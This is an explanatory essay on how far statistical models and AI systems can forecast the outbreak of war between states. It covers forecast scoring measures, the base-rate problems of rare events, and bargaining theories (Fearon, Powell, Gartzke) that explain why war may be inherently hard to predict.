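# The limits of machine forecasting of war, and what they mean for delegating strategic decisions

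## What is a forecast of war, and how is it scored?

Conflict forecasting estimates how likely armed conflict is to begin, spread or escalate in a given place over a given period. Academics use statistical models, and intelligence services rely largely on judgment. Prediction markets, where people bet money on events, and AI systems now produce forecasts too. Wars between states are the gravest of these conflicts and among the rarest, and scholars disagree about whether anyone can predict their outbreak. Some attribute the difficulty to sparse data and weak models, which time and money could improve. Others hold that surprise is part of how wars start, because leaders who clearly saw a war coming would usually find a way to settle the dispute without fighting. The answer affects how far governments should let machine forecasts guide, or even determine, their decisions on war and peace.

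Such forecasts already have customers in finance and an audience in government. Fortune's *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (2026) reports that the people who model natural catastrophes for insurers, banks and investors are adapting their methods to war. Verisk Maplecroft, a risk consultancy, sells an index that gives the probability of war in a country over the coming 12 months. RAND, an American research organisation, has an AI model that estimates the probability of events such as Iran's regime surviving into 2027, and it wants policymakers to see how sanctions or diplomacy would change those probabilities. A government that trusts a bad forecast risks more than the money an insurer would lose, because it may mobilise against a neighbour that had no plan to attack or fail to respond to one that did.

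### War, crisis and forecast

Checking whether a forecast of war came true requires a threshold for what counts as a war. Correlates of War, a research project that catalogues wars, requires sustained combat between organised armed forces and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Global Conflict Trends* sets its threshold at 500 deaths, so a clash that kills 800 soldiers can count as a war in its dataset but not in Correlates of War.

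War onset is the start of a war where there was none. North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950 was an onset, whereas North Vietnam's spring offensive of March 1972 escalated a war that was already years old. The difference matters for judging forecasters because it takes little skill to predict that a war in progress will continue next month.

A crisis falls between ordinary peace and war. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, define it as a situation in which a state's top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. On 10 April 1973, for example, Israel put its forces on full alert because it expected an Egyptian attack. No attack came, and the crisis faded in late June. The current edition of the project's dataset, *Version 16*, covers 512 crises between 1918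 and 2021.

A machine forecast is a probability that a statistical model or an AI system assigns to a stated event happening by a stated date, such as a 20% chance of war between two named states by 31 December. Whether a forecast proves right can depend on the date. A forecast in April 1973 that Egypt and Israel would go to war by the end of June would have been wrong, but with a December deadline it would have been right, because Egypt attacked in October.

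### Measures of a good forecast

It is almost impossible to mark a single forecast right or wrong. Fortune reported that Verisk's back-test showed a 66% probability of war in Iran in early January 2026, and the war began on 28 February. If war had not broken out, the forecast would not have been plainly wrong either, because it left about a one-in-three chance of no war. Analysts therefore score many forecasts together, and they need several measures because a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another.

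Forecasters start from the base rate, which is how often the event happens in a defined class of cases, before considering the details of the case at hand. If 17 of every 100 crises end in war, the base rate of war in a crisis is 17%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. A forecaster can achieve this without any insight. If about 17% of crises lead to war, someone who gives every crisis a 17% chance of war will be well calibrated in the long run but will never tell a dangerous crisis from a harmless one.

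Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher probabilities to cases that end in war than to cases that do not. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen case that ended in war than to a randomly chosen case that did not, so a model that ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly has an AUC of 0.9. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) notes that a score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The curve plots the share of wars that a model catches (its recall) against the share of peaceful cases that it wrongly flags (its false positive rate), for every possible alarm threshold. The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a model whose numbers are all ten times too high can still have a perfect score.

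Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be right. *Tipping Points* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that put 125 cases at high risk of a dispute between states. Only 44 of them had one, so the model's precision was 35%.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

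Here $p_i$ is the probability given to case $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Verisk's 66% for Iran would score (0.66 − 1)², or about 0.12. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, which *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) treats as a useful upper bound. That bound is too lenient for rare events, because forecasting 17% in every crisis scores 0.14 without using any knowledge of the crisis.

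### Eighteen thousand pairs and one war

The rarity of war undermines several of these measures. A world of 190 states contains 190 × 189 / 2 = 17,955 pairs. Suppose one pair goes to war each year. This is a reasonable round number, since the Center for Systemic Peace counts 1.37 new interstate wars a year during the Cold War and 0.52 a year from then until 2016.

A model that catches 90% of wars and wrongly flags only 1% of peaceful pairs would raise 0.9 correct alarms and about 180 false ones in an average year. Its precision would be 0.9 divided by 180.4, or 0.5%. Yet if the model only sorts pairs into alarms and non-alarms, and ties count as half right, its AUC is 0.945, which most readers would consider excellent. For half of its alarms to be right, it could flag only about one peaceful pair in 20,000.

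The two numbers diverge because recall is a share of the wars and the false positive rate is a share of the peaceful cases, so neither changes when the number of peaceful cases grows from a hundred to eighteen thousand. Precision falls, because there are more false alarms. Cranmer and Desmarais, in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), therefore call the curve used to compute the AUC "generally inappropriate when examining rare events" and recommend one that plots precision against recall. *Triangulating War* (2018), a study of fatal disputes between states since 1816, uses the same curve on the ground that peace is fairly easy to predict. A forecaster who guesses at random scores 0.5 on the AUC, but the area under the precision–recall curve for the same forecaster equals the base rate, which is about 0.00006 for all pairs of states.

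The Brier score also gives odd results here. A model that never predicts war scores about 0.00006, close to the perfect score of 0. The model above, if it treats each alarm as a certainty, scores 0.01, about 180 times worse. If it instead assigns the correct 0.5% probability to each alarm, it beats a forecaster who quotes the base rate for every pair, but by less than half of one percent. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, which forecasts deaths in small map squares across Africa and the Middle East. Fewer than 0.4% of those squares see deadly state-based conflict in an average month. Their models beat the benchmarks by such small margins that they ran a simulation to check whether the gains were meaningful, and it indicated that they were.

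An alarm that is right 0.5% of the time is still informative, because the pair of states it flags is about ninety times more likely to fight than the average pair. Its usefulness depends on who receives it. Insurers price small probabilities across many policies, so they can do well without knowing which ships will be hit. Soon after the Iran war began, Lloyd's of London quoted war-risk premiums of up to 1% of a ship's value for a voyage through the Strait of Hormuz. But no government can mobilise 180 times a year on false alarms, and deciding how to respond to a true one takes strategic judgment as well as a probability.

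### Starting from a crisis

Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, objects that all pairs of states are the wrong reference class, because they include pairs like Indonesia and Bolivia, which nobody expects to go to war. Analysts are asked about war once troops have moved or a leader has issued an ultimatum, so the useful base rate is how often such situations escalate. Using the crisis dataset, Rao reports that about a quarter of crises since 1945 involved no violence, about a third saw minor clashes, another quarter saw serious clashes, and 17% reached full-scale war.

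We can repeat the calculation on 100 such crises with a model that catches 90% of the wars but also wrongly flags 10% of the crises that stop short of war.

| | All pairs of states, one year | 100 crises |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 17,955 | 100 |
| Wars | 1 | 17 |
| Wars caught (90%) | 0.9 | 15.3 |
| False alarms | 180 (1% of peaceful pairs) | 8.3 (10% of other crises) |
| Precision | 0.5% | 65% |
| AUC, if the model only sorts cases into alarms and non-alarms | 0.945 | 0.90 |

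Although the false positive rate is ten times higher and the AUC is lower, an alarm is about 130 times as likely to be correct. Almost all of that improvement comes from the choice of cases, which also keeps the workload manageable. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), written for a project that supports US Strategic Command, counts 300 crises from 1963 to 2019, or about five a year. At that rate, the model would raise a false alarm about once every two years.

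Chen and colleagues describe a model of war occurrence with rates close to 90% and 10%. It caught 13 of 15 wars (87%) and wrongly flagged 17 of 149 peaceful cases (11%). Its precision was only 43%, because wars made up 9% of its cases rather than 17%.

The 17% is not quite a rate of war onset. Brecher and Wilkenfeld's dataset includes crises triggered by a full-scale attack and crises that arise during an existing war. Suppose that half of the 17 wars were under way when the crisis began. Leaving those cases out gives 8.5 wars in 91.5 crises, and precision drops from 65% to 48%. The 65% figure is therefore probably too high for a forecaster who wants to warn before fighting starts.

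Rao also breaks the rates down by what set the crisis off, this time counting serious clashes together with full-scale war:

| Opening act | Example from the dataset | Reached serious clashes or war |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, direct or indirect | Chinese ambush of Soviet forces on the Ussuri River, 1969 | 61% |
| Non-violent military move | Pakistan moves a brigade towards the Kashmir district of Poonch, 1951 | 19% |
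| Verbal, political or economic act | Proposals to make Cyprus a unitary state alarm Turkey, 1963 | 23% |

The 61% is high partly because a crisis that opens with shooting is already part of the way to serious fighting. Mobilisations and shows of force led to serious fighting no more often than words and sanctions did, which is more surprising. The gap of four percentage points is too small to rely on with a few hundred crises. It may also reflect how cases get into the data, because a speech counts as the start of a crisis only if it led some government to expect fighting.

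Crises also escalated more often when leaders saw a threat to their state's existence, with 69% reaching serious clashes or war, compared with 37% when less was at stake. To use these figures, a forecaster must work out what the leaders believe without the benefit of hindsight. The dataset's coders date the start of a crisis from leaders' diaries, memoirs and speeches, but during a crisis an outsider has only the speeches.

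### Two reasons a forecast can fail

Suppose a model reaches 65% precision and then stops improving. Its data may be poor or its design weak. Statisticians call the resulting uncertainty reducible, or epistemic, because better data and models would shrink it. The other possible reason is irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which would remain even with the best model and all the information obtainable before the event.

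Both poor data and apparent randomness make war hard to forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues list economic and political figures that arrive too late, governments that misreport them, and conflict records that depend on what journalists chose to cover. Very similar conditions have also led to widely different outcomes, though Mittermaier and colleagues leave open how much of this apparent randomness is really missing data. Chen and colleagues name four barriers to predicting escalation. Two are that crises are few and that good data on them are scarce. The other two come from strategy, because states avoid moves that an opponent can easily anticipate and have an incentive to settle any dispute whose dangers both sides can see. Chen and colleagues expect more data and better methods to lower some of these barriers, "but some are unresolvable".

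Information theory gives the distinction an exact form. Let $Y$ be the outcome (war or no war), $D$ the data in hand, and $J$ the hidden facts that govern the case. Then

$$H(Y \mid D) = H(Y \mid J, D) + I(J; Y \mid D)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome given the data. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster knew the hidden facts, and the second is how much knowing them would reduce the total.

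Suppose a hundred crises have identical troop counts, speeches and trade figures, and half of them end in war. The leaders may all have decided in secret, with half of them bluffing, or none may have decided, leaving the outcome to accidents in the coming weeks. The best forecast from the data is 50% in both cases, with a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.5, so no track record could show which case is true. A source inside the cabinet would make the forecast nearly certain if the leaders had already decided, but nothing would if the outcome depended on accidents.

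More years of the same troop counts would not help in either case. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, uncertainty that only a different kind of information can reduce, and uncertainty that nothing can reduce. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is "itself a modeling choice", because what counts as chance depends on which variables the analyst has put in the model.

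The central question in forecasting a war is which kind of uncertainty dominates beforehand. Answering it requires a theory of why wars start as well as scores. In particular, the theory must cover what leaders know about their own strength and intentions but have reason to hide from rivals, and so from forecasters.

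## Why do states fight when a deal would cost both sides less?

If two states fight for a year and the loser gives up a province, both would have done better had the loser handed it over at the start. Neither side knows the result beforehand, but both know that fighting will cost them something. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most accounts of war skip this point. A government's belief that it would gain from a war does not explain why it fights, because it could use the threat of war to negotiate a similar gain. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops a war, but not why the two sides failed to find a bargain that both preferred.

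### The hundred-dollar dispute

Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. This is each side's reservation price, the least it will accept rather than fight. In whole dollars, every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits are the bargaining range.

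More generally, let $p$ be state A's chance of winning, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the costs of war to A and B as shares of the stakes. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share $x$ satisfies

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

The width of this range is $c_A + c_B$, the total amount a war would destroy. A change in military strength moves the range without changing its width. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, A's reservation price becomes $60 and B's falls to zero, but there is still a $40 range of deals that both prefer to fighting. An observer who works out which side is stronger can therefore predict who will get the better deal, but not yet whether there will be a war.

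Fearon argues that when the stakes seem impossible to divide, as with a throne, states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Robert Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even a lottery for the whole prize would be better for both sides than a war with the same odds, if the loser could be trusted to honour the result.

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war can disappear when they disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory and expects to lose $20 by fighting, each wants at least $80 of the $100. At that cost, no deal is possible once both sides rate their own chances above 70%. In early 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. If we put the Russians' confidence at 95% and keep the $20 costs, Russia would have demanded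 at least $75 and Japan at least $30, which is $5 more than there was to share.

Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces such disagreements to private information, which one side has and the other lacks. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region than the Russians had on Japan's, and it knew how far a decade of reform had improved its own army. Telling the Russians would have achieved little, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Most European observers, though not Japan's new British allies, also expected a Russian victory, so an outside forecaster would probably have misjudged the odds too.

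### Why rivals cannot simply ask

States also hide how much they are willing to suffer. Suppose A can make only one demand, which B must accept or fight over, and the odds are still even. War would cost B $10 if it is resolute and $40 if it is reluctant. A resolute B will therefore accept no less than $40 of the $100, while a reluctant B will settle for $10.

A can demand $60, which either kind of B will accept, or demand $90 and risk a war. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is reluctant, demanding $90 is worth 0.7 × $90 + 0.3 × $30 = $72 on average, which is more than $60. A therefore demands $90. A makes no error in doing so, even though it accepts a 30% chance of a war that demanding $60 would have avoided.

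B could announce that it is resolute. But a reluctant B would make the same announcement, because it would get $40 instead of $10 if A believed it. This is B's incentive to misrepresent. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand, so the risk of war stays at 30%. Fearon proves a general version of this result for cases where B loses nothing by talking and A does not choose its demand at random.

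In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor did not want his country to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how strongly it backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do.

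An outsider who knows only what A knows cannot improve on A's 30% estimate. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

A signal of resolve is more credible when it is costly. In the example, a reluctant B would pay up to $30 to pass for a resolute one, so a gesture that costs less doesn't show that B is resolute. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilising troops, or tie their own hands with a public pledge that would hurt them at home if they broke it. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested both methods and two others in experiments, and found that all four made a signal more credible when the costs were high.

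Costly signals do not remove the danger of war, and Fearon notes that they can add to it. Actions that carry a real risk of war best separate resolute states from bluffers, because resolute states fear war less. Leaders who have staked their reputation on a threat also find it harder to back down.

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) doubts that leaders tie their hands much. Drawing mainly on Cold War crises, he argues that they keep their commitments flexible to avoid being dragged into the wrong war. If he is right, an alliance treaty or a presidential warning gives an observer less information than the theory of tied hands implies.

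Anyone with satellite images can see a mobilisation, but the rival sees it too and may give way. The same troop movements can therefore come before a settlement or a war, which may be one reason Rao found that shows of force led to serious fighting no more often than words and sanctions did.

Observers can also see an act without knowing how the other side understood it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give the example of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Most Americans thought it was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

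### Promises that expire

War can also break out when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields $10 a year for ten years, or $100 in all, and each knows the other's strength, costs and intentions exactly. One state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but its rival is growing so fast that the chance will drop to 20% next year and stay there. War costs each side $20, and the winner gets all the remaining income.

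Fighting now is worth $50 to the declining state and $10 to the rising one, or $60 in total. A deal that paid the declining state $7 a year and the rising one $3 would be worth $70 and $30 to them, so there should be plenty of room for an agreement.

The rising state will have no reason to stick to those terms next year, when it could get 0.8 × $90 − $20 = $52 by fighting. It will then accept no less than $52 of the remaining $90, which leaves the declining state at most $38. Even if the declining state takes the whole $10 this year, it ends up with $48, which is less than the $50 it can expect from attacking now. This is a commitment problem, because both sides would prefer the deal to war but the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep it.

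| | Chance of winning falls from 70% to 20% | Chance of winning falls from 70% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's value of war now | $50 | $50 |
| Least the rising state will accept from year two | $52 | $43 |
| Most the declining state can get by waiting | $48 | $57 |
| Outcome | War now | A peaceful deal is possible |

Peace is possible if the decline is somewhat smaller. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the amount the rising state could get by fighting increases by more than peace would save. In the first column, that amount increases by $42 (from $10 to $52), and peace would save $40.

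The declining state in this example attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon finds traces of this reasoning in 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise ten years later. He thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, but did not cause the war by itself.

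Powell shows that the same rule covers two other situations. One is a large advantage to striking first. If whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time, each side can expect $55 from a surprise attack in the $100 dispute, and no split gives both sides that much. The other is a dispute over territory that provides military strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted in order to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the gain to press for more.

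Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information. Private information explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. It also fits the Second World War badly, because Britain became less willing to meet Hitler's aims as it grew surer of them. If Britain had merely been unsure how much he wanted, learning the answer should have led to a deal. A few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

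Powell acknowledges that this reading depends on a judgement about what would have happened if both governments had known everything, and that uncertainty affected the timing. Hitler called off an attack on Poland planned for 26 August 1939 after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with the Poles and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell doubts that Hitler would have forced the crisis that year if he had known Britain would stand firm, but thinks he was prepared to fight Britain eventually. On this account, a forecaster in 1938 could have correctly predicted a major war but got the year wrong.

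Shifts in power are much easier to observe than a state's resolve. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimates states' future strength with a statistical model, and finds that a state becomes more likely to be attacked as its expected chance of winning a future war rises. Individual preventive wars can sometimes be identified as possibilities years ahead. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, written in 2013, Kocher listed an American war to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons as a possible preventive war, and a conflict between the United States and China as a less pressing but more serious one. The Iran war began more than twelve years later, and the United States and China have not fought.

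Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace holds. War is more likely when a state might be able to hide its programme, because its rivals may then strike without conclusive evidence. So the shifts that are easiest to record in a dataset may be the least likely to cause a war.

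Powell describes another cause of war that requires no shift in power. Deterring an enemy for decades can cost more than fighting it once. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that paying indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Outsiders can often estimate what a state spends on its forces, but not how long its leaders think they can afford it.

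### Leaders who profit and leaders who misjudge

So far this section has treated each state as a single person who bears the losses of war and collects the gains. In real wars, the people who decide to fight rarely lose the most. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli measure this gap by dividing the leader's share of the gains from war by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk.

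Suppose two countries have $100 each. War costs each of them $20, the winner takes another $30 from the loser, and the odds are even. Each country can expect to gain $15 and lose $35, so war leaves both worse off on average. But a leader who receives 30% of the gains and bears only 10% of the losses expects to gain $4.50 and lose $3.50, and so prefers to fight. If the other country's leader has no such bias, a payment of $4 can buy peace, provided the first leader keeps the bargain. The first leader's share would be $1.20, which is more than the $1 they expect from war. If both leaders have the same bias, both want war and no payment will prevent it.

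The gain can also be political. Powell shows that a ruling faction may reject a good settlement if victory would improve its chances of staying in power. Outsiders can see some of this, since they usually know whether voters, a parliament or a party can remove a leader. But these constraints change slowly. In *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* (Modern War Institute), the economist Christopher Blattman traces Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to Vladimir Putin's twenty-year concentration of power. For much of that time, Russia intimidated other neighbours and few of the disputes led to fighting.

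Leaders also make mistakes that secrecy doesn't explain. A rational leader whose rival refuses to back down should consider whether the rival is stronger than expected. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case of a leader in a crisis lowering their estimate of victory for this reason. He took this as a sign that errors of judgement may matter more than military secrets when governments disagree about who would win. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and advisers often overstate how precise their information is, especially when they exclude diplomats from the assessment or when the leader has never seen combat. Outsiders can look up whether a leader has seen combat and can sometimes find out whether diplomats attend the meetings.

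None of these traits is rare among governments that stay at peace. Blattman points out that in the fifteen years before 1914, Europe's leaders got through a British–French standoff in Sudan, Austria's seizure of Bosnia and two Balkan wars without a continental war. A forecaster who predicted one in each crisis because of the leaders' nationalism and poor judgement would have been wrong every time until 1914.

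## Does bargaining theory make the outbreak of war unpredictable?

Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) implies that nobody could have reliably told the crisis of July 1914 apart from the earlier ones that Europe had survived. In a statistical model, the error term collects whatever the variables fail to account for. Gartzke accepts Fearon's account of why states fight and argues that the outbreak of war would belong in the error term even if researchers had the right variables and perfect data. He expects researchers to become good at anticipating crises, but thinks their forecasts of which crises turn into wars will be "little better than the naive predictions of random chance".

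Gartzke's premise has become more widely accepted since then. Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that scholars once saw states as seeking victory and now understand war as a failure of bargaining. If Gartzke reasons correctly from that premise, the leading theory of why wars happen also explains why nobody can predict a particular war.

### What the offer already contains

In Fearon's model, a difference in strength that both governments can see affects who gets what, but not whether they fight. Gartzke extends this to anything a government can learn about its rival. If a government notices that rivals of a certain kind tend to fight, it will demand less of them, and they will no longer be more likely to fight than others.

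A rival's willingness to suffer determines whether it accepts an offer, but the government making the offer does not know how much the rival will endure. Whether the demand turns out to be too high is therefore a matter of luck to that government and to any outsider who knows no more.

War could still be predictable if observers could tell which governments regularly underrated their rivals' willingness to fight and which overrated it. Gartzke rules this out by assuming that governments are rational. A government that kept underrating its rivals would keep getting into wars, so it would do better to change its beliefs. On this assumption, governments can be badly wrong in a given crisis, but their errors average out and no visible trait predicts them.

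Bluffing makes war harder to predict. A bluff works only if a reluctant state looks like a resolute one, so observers cannot tell beforehand which states will fight. Uncertainty and bluffing cannot lead to war every time, because some states will accept what the other side offers, and reluctant states would stop bluffing if it always ended in war. Gartzke concludes that every sample of wars has a "shadow sample" of crises that met the same conditions but ended peacefully.

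A historian who traces a war to an arms race and a frightened cabinet may have found real preconditions, but the same preconditions will have ended in peace elsewhere. Those peaceful cases do not refute the explanation. Gartzke therefore trusts large samples more than case studies, but he thinks that even from large samples, researchers mostly learn to predict peace. States with no quarrel, or no means of reaching each other, are easy to identify, but he sees no way to tell which of the states that could fight will do so.

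### Poker, archery and share prices

Gartzke imagines a poker game in which each player keeps the same hand in every round. The players would soon learn one another's hands, the weak would stop betting, and the strong would win almost nothing. Shuffling the deck keeps the game going because it keeps the players uncertain. He then adds an official who burns part of each player's money with a torch after every round. Players who could see all the cards would settle at once to save their money. The torch stands for war, so explaining a war means explaining why some players don't settle before part of their money is burned.

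When two poker players have similar cards and one bets while the other folds, the one who bets is more optimistic. Gartzke argues that if an onlooker could spot the optimists in advance, the other players could too, and would take their money until they grew cautious.

In a footnote he compares crises to the stock market. A share price already reflects what investors know, so only news moves it, which nobody can know beforehand. Gleditsch (2022) calls the evidence for such efficient markets "somewhat mixed" in *One without the Other?* and mentions bubbles and irrational investors. Errors seem less likely to average out in crises than in markets. Thousands of investors can profit from correcting a mispriced share any working day, whereas a crisis usually involves a few governments whose leaders may never have faced one before.

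Gartzke anticipates part of this objection by comparing a state to an archer who adjusts to the wind and whose arrows land near the target on average. He suggests that such skill could come from practice or from selection, since talented archers get more chances to shoot. Few leaders get much practice at deciding on war. Selection may help more, although voters and parties choose leaders for many reasons besides their judgement of foreign rivals.

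Even in a perfectly efficient market, where nobody could predict whether a share will rise tomorrow, an analyst can predict that a small mining company's shares will probably swing more than a water utility's. Gartzke's original proof rules out that kind of forecast in a crisis, but the proof contains a mistake.

### The corrected proof

The proof uses Fearon's hundred-dollar dispute. A and B have even odds of winning a war, and war would cost A $20. A doesn't know B's cost $c$, only that it is equally likely to be any value between zero and an upper limit $C$, which Gartzke assumes is no more than $50. A makes one demand $d$, and B accepts it or fights. Fighting is worth $50 - c$ to B and accepting is worth $100 - d$, so B accepts any demand up to $50 + c$. If war would cost B $12, for example, B accepts any demand up to $62.

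In Gartzke's version, A demands the most that an opponent with the average cost would accept. The average cost is $C/2$, so A demands $50 + C/2$. The half of possible opponents with lower costs refuse, so the probability of war is one half whatever the value of $C$.

A rational A would not make that demand. In Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, a published correction, Gartzke and a co-author point out that A must also take its own cost of war into account. B refuses a demand of $d$ with probability $(d-50)/C$, and A then gets its war payoff of $30. Otherwise A gets $d$. Its expected payoff is

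$$U_A(d) = \frac{d-50}{C}\times 30 + \left(1-\frac{d-50}{C}\right)\times d$$

If A asks for one more dollar, it gains that dollar whenever B still accepts. But the chance of war rises by $1/C$, and a war costs A the difference between $d$ and $30. A should raise its demand until the gain and the loss are equal:

$$1-\frac{d-50}{C} = \frac{d-30}{C}$$

Solving for $d$ gives the best demand, and putting that demand back into the probability of refusal gives the risk of war:

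$$d^* = 40 + \frac{C}{2} \qquad\qquad P(\text{war}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{10}{C}$$

If $C$ is $20 or less, A asks for $50, which every B accepts, and there is no war.

| Most that war could cost B ($C$) | Demand in the 1999 proof | Risk of war | A's best demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 | 50% | $50 | 0% |
| $30 | $65 | 50% | $55 | 17% |
| $40 | $70 | 50% | $60 | 25% |
| $50 | $75 | 50% | $65 | 30% |

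When $C$ is $50, demanding $65 is worth $54.50 to A on average, compared with $52.50 for the $75 demand in the original proof. The archer comparison obscures this difference, because an archer aims at the centre if a miss on either side is equally bad. Here, a demand that is slightly too low loses a few dollars, while one that is slightly too high starts a war, so A deliberately demands less than its best estimate of what its rival will accept. In 1999 Gartzke wrote that if wars occurred in less than about half of these crises, states must be overestimating their rivals. In the corrected version, wars are rarer than that even though states' estimates are right on average.

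The risk also depends on A's own cost, which an outsider may be able to estimate. With $C$ at $50, the risk is 40% if war would cost A $10, 10% if it would cost A $40, and the original 50% if it would cost A nothing.

*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) has a similar result for conflict within a country. A government that is fairly sure of its position chooses a division of resources that guarantees peace. Above some level of uncertainty, it prefers to risk war, and further uncertainty makes war more likely. In a simulation, the likelihood rises steeply. Rebels whose only leverage is the threat of violence benefit from increasing the uncertainty, even if no war follows.

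### Risks above one half

Other models produce risks above 50%. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar analyse a state that does not know whether its rival is strong or weak. If the two are dividing $100, war costs each side $10, and the rival would win 70% of the time if strong and 30% if weak, then a strong rival will accept no less than $60 and a weak one will accept $20. The uncertain state can offer $60 and avoid war, or offer $20 and fight if the rival is strong. By their formula, the low offer is worth the risk as long as the chance of a strong rival is no more than two in three, so the risk of war can be that high.

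A state that thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is strong will therefore make the low offer, and war will follow 60% of the time if its belief is accurate. If the state raises its estimate to 70%, it makes the generous offer and the risk of war drops to zero. A forecaster who knew the state's beliefs exactly would do far better than chance in such a crisis, but an error of a few percentage points could lead the forecaster to confuse a crisis that will probably end in war with one that cannot end in war.

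Slantchev and Tarar describe the result as war through mutual optimism, because it needs both an uncertain state that likes its chances and a rival that really is strong. The uncertain state's optimism may show in its offer, but the rival's strength stays hidden until it refuses. Fey and Ramsay had argued that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states. Slantchev and Tarar replied that Fey and Ramsay's models produce no war only because they let one state impose peace terms on an opponent that would rather fight.

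Fey and Ramsay (2007) warn in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that it is usually unclear whether a result from one bargaining game would hold in another. Their warning applies to every percentage above. A single take-it-or-leave-it demand is a crude model of a crisis that may involve weeks of offers, and the risks would change if the governments could make counter-offers. The case against an automatic 50% does not depend on the exact figures, because it needs only a few plausible games that produce different risks.

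### The best possible forecaster

Coletta and Gartzke's formula can be used to calculate how accurate a forecast could be, though they do not do so themselves. Suppose war would cost A $20 in each of 200 crises. B's cost could be anything up to $50 in 100 of them (the risky group) and is at most $20 in the other 100 (the safe group). A perfect forecaster, who knows everything except B's actual cost, assigns a 30% chance of war to each risky crisis and zero to each safe one. On average 30 wars break out, all in the risky group.

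Of the 170 peaceful crises, 100 are in the safe group, and the forecaster ranks every war above them. The other 70 received the same 30% forecast as the wars, so they count as ties, worth half each. The AUC, which is the share of pairs of one war and one peaceful crisis ranked correctly, is therefore (100 + 35) / 170, or about 0.79. Nobody without inside information could expect to beat that score in this set of crises.

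The forecaster's Brier score is 0.105, better than the 0.128 from forecasting the 15% base rate for every crisis. But within the risky group, the forecaster cannot tell the 30 wars from the 70 settlements. Raising an alarm for all 100 crises would catch every war, but 70% of the alarms would be false.

Adding safe crises makes the forecaster look even better. With 900 safe crises and 100 risky ones, the AUC rises to 0.96, although the forecaster's predictions for the risky crises are no better and 70% of the alarms are still false. In 1999, Gartzke made the same complaint about statistical studies of war, arguing that most of their predictive power comes from ruling out states that were never going to fight.

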